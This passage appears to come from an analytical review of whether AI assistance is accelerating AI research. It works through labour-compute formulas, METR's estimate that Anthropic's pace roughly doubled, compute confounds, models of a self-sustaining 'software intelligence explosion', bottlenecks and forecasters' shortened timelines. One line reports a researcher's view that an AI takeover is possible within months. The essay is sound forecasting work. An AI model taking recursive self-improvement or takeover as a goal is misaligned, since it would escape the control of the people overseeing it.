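Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Kwa applies this formula to the overall R&D speed-up and finds that a doubling needs an uplift of only 3.5, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Changing one assumption at a time leads from this figure to Cotra's:

| Assumptions | Uplift needed to double the pace |
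|---|---|
| Labour's weight is 0.55, and the formula covers all progress | 3.5 |
| The formula covers only better methods, which supply 60% of progress | 5.9 |
| Labour's weight is 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Ideas have become harder to find since the speed-up began | about 10 |

The exponent's value matters little. The largest difference comes from whether the formula covers all progress or only methods. Cotra's version covers only methods, which seems closer to what Greenblatt meant. Greenblatt has estimated that a fourfold gain in labour would speed up overall progress about 1.75 times. Applying the exponent to methods alone gives 1.7, while applying it to all progress would give 2.1. So a 3.5-fold gain in labour is probably too small to double the overall pace.

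Anthropic itself was much more pessimistic in the spring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. An uplift of 40 for a doubling implies an exponent of just 0.19. The assumptions give these speed-ups for the same uplift, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Researcher uplift | Labour's weight 0.55, methods only | Labour's weight 0.5, methods only | Anthropic's April estimate |
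|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The first row uses the 1.6-fold gain that Greenblatt estimated for Mythos Preview's users. Todd converted this to a 1.2-fold increase in progress, in line with the first two columns. Kwa's code-based estimate of 2.5 gives a speed-up of 1.35 to 1.4 for the spring. If METR is right that AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level by October, the exponent of 0.19 was too low, because with that exponent even a 12-fold uplift would not have raised the pace that much.

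### The chips used for experiments

These conversions assume that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, which may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy them more chips, since untested ideas are useless. METR's finding about training compute does not show how much compute Anthropic used for experiments. Allowing for a proportional increase in experiment compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

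A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose labour and experiment compute both reach twice the level their old trends would have given, so that methods improve twice as fast. Labour alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. Compute alone would have raised it by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which is 37% of the gain and leaves 63% for labour. Neither calculation is more correct, so anyone estimating AI's share needs to explain how they count gains that required both labour and compute.

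The extra chips could also count as an effect of AI if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers faster. That would restore METR's figure but change what it means for policy. Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for regulating R&D compute, because restricting it would remove a large part of the acceleration. The argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and records of how much compute went to experiments each month would show whether it did so.

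A threshold that counts only AI's contribution leaves out growth in compute. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold each year (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

### When the loop sustains itself

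A doubled pace does not show that the speed-up feeds on itself. That depends on whether returns to research effort outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas. A common way to write this is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Here *S* is the efficiency of the best methods, *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to effort, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

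Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β). If *r* is above 1, progress keeps speeding up, and researchers call this a software intelligence explosion because it needs no extra hardware. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is improving itself.

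The early stages look alike. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes four months, the formula gives:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 months | 4.3 months | 4.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 3.7 months | 3.5 months | 2.1 months |

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. This method is simple, but the result depends heavily on what they count as an input.

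If efficiency improves about sixfold a year (2.6 doublings), as estimated, and research labour doubled every year, then counting labour alone gives an *r* of 2.6, far above the threshold. But experiment compute was growing too. If it tripled every year and Greenblatt's weights are right, total inputs grew by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.58 = 1.26 doublings a year, which lowers *r* to 2.0. During an explosion on fixed chips, only labour would grow, so each doubling of efficiency would add 0.55 of a doubling to research effort. Multiplying 2.0 by 0.55 gives 1.1, barely enough for the loop to sustain itself.

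On these assumptions, the loop would sustain itself if efficiency rose more than about fivefold a year. Reasonable estimates fall both above and below that rate, since using a different value for compute can change an estimate of sixfold to 2.5-fold or 25-fold. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the loop would be self-sustaining.

Methods that work better at larger scale could also make past progress look more repeatable than it is. If a method improved after discovery because training runs grew, a lab with fixed compute would not get the same benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare methods over months, during which compute grows only modestly.

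Davidson's example uses invented numbers. In 2025, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it uses new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the result, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 operations, the new methods match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold, or about a quarter fewer doublings. This correction matters little if *r* is 2, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9 and turn an explosion into a slowdown. Davidson wants AI companies to publish both comparisons.

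### Bottlenecks

Most of the researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by the research group Forethought, named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint on accelerating progress. More AI researchers can design better experiments or stop bad ones early, but they will eventually have to wait for the same chips.

The formula used so far may understate this problem. It allows labour to make up for missing compute without limit, however inefficiently. If the two are stronger complements, the pace of methods might instead be

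2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

With compute unchanged, a tenfold uplift then speeds up progress in methods only 1.8-fold. Even infinitely fast researchers would speed it up only twofold, less than the 2.7-fold speedup needed to double the pace of overall progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's result as evidence against bottlenecks this strong, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster compute growth. Tadepalli's argument weakens that inference. If Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute faster than before, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Even if Davidson is right, experiments could become the limit at three or four times the old pace. Davidson has considered bottlenecks of that kind the most plausible all along, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

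Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Tasks that humans still do set a different limit. As long as the mix of work stays the same, Amdahl's law means that the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. A tenfold uplift would require at least 90% of a researcher's former work to become nearly instant, or all of it to become ten times faster. A 3.5-fold uplift could leave 28% of the work unchanged. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by choosing projects that need more of what AI does well, such as large numbers of cheap experiments. This is harder when the slow part is deciding which question to ask, a task agents have done badly.

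Automating the last of these tasks would speed up AI progress a lot, even if the feedback loop then failed to sustain itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to do all AI R&D would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, a list of specific things such AI could do and a simple model of labour and compute. Davidson expects full automation to make overall AI progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration.

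Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson think the first link was much stronger than expected, the second stronger and the third slightly stronger.

Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise their estimate of the third link more. If the rate of progress doubled without much help from AI, each unit of research effort must have become more productive, perhaps through reinforcement learning. If that higher productivity lasts, it would also strengthen the loop once AI does supply the labour. But a burst of gains from a new method may not last, in which case it is weak evidence about future returns.

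### One slope, two kinds of loop

Suppose that Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year and has just risen by 30. In a fading loop, a better set of tools arrives at once and ideas then get harder faster than the tools improve. In a compounding loop, the help starts small and grows. Both could produce the same total after a year:

| Points gained | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
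|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading: pace falls from 2.3 times the old one towards 1 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 30 | 48 |
| Steady: pace stays at 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Compounding: pace rises from 1.7 to 3.1 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 30 | 72 |

During the first year, both curves stay within 1.5 points of the steady line, about half the error in a single model's score, so a straight line fits all three cases well. By the end of the second year, the fading and compounding loops are 24 points apart, but the forecast is much less useful by then.

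Delays make this worse. If a model's help takes six months to affect its successors, an index that covers October 2025 to October 2026 mostly reflects help from models that staff used between April 2025 and April 2026. Surveys of uplift in October 2026 measure help that has hardly affected the index yet.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify in Mythos Preview and confidently attributed those gains to human research, not to the weaker models available at the time. Mowshowitz points out that this check covers only the period before Mythos Preview was available. The model could not have helped to create its own score, and any effect of using it would appear only months later. A model produced by ordinary research could therefore still start an AI-driven acceleration.

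The delay also makes it possible to test the reported uplift, which staff put at fourfold in March and 12-fold in the autumn. If both figures were right and labour and compute carry equal weight, this tripling should soon make methods improve about 1.7 times (the square root of 3) as fast as they would have with the March uplift. With a delay of six months, most of this would show up by mid-2027. If the slope doesn't change, either the reported gains were inflated or harder ideas and scarce compute are cancelling them out. Monthly records of new compute multipliers would show the change sooner than scores of finished models.

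### What forecasters make of it

Before 2026, few forecasters expected a large speed-up soon. At a workshop in July 2025, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to accelerate progress dramatically, and some saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

The pilot survey that METR published the following month quantified the disagreement. It asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at general forecasting, for the probability of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

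If AI could outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, while the experts would hardly change theirs. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks. METR later estimated a doubling, which is less than a threefold acceleration, but it came before agents had passed the month-long test that would have raised the superforecasters' estimate.

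Soon after Mythos Preview's announcement, Todd considered a fluke or an unusually large training run a more plausible explanation for its lead than a research feedback loop, because a 1.2-fold speed-up could not explain the lead. Todd still thought existing trends would probably lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion within three to four years, or one to two if progress accelerated. One sign Todd was watching for was whether the next one or two major releases also beat the trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in November. Mowshowitz quotes a more recent extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

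Greenblatt had expected only a small speed-up from AI in 2026. Naam was more sceptical about the loop as a whole, and argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September against expecting rapid recursive self-improvement. METR's November assessment then changed several forecasts at once.

Cotra's argument is the simplest. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month, and better models keep speeding them up, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which a year of doubled progress cannot establish. Cotra presents compounding as a reasonable default expectation rather than a finding.

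The AI Futures Project revised its forecast more formally in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8, for AI's 80% share, gives about 1.74.) That speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

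All members of the team now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
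|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

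The methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date also depends on treating the speed-up of 1.7 as if it were a measurement. If METR's evidence is five times as likely with a speed-up this large as without one, a prior chance of 4% should rise to only 17%. The team has other reasons to revise its model, but it could not determine why the old one had been wrong. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the full model gave a later date, because the growth since then looked less extreme.

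Most of the simple methods ignore any further acceleration from automation. The straight-line forecast gives 2027 without assuming an explosion. So someone can reject the idea of a self-sustaining loop and still expect very capable AI researchers soon. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

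Others have also shortened their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

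Even people sceptical of the shortest forecasts no longer dismiss them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
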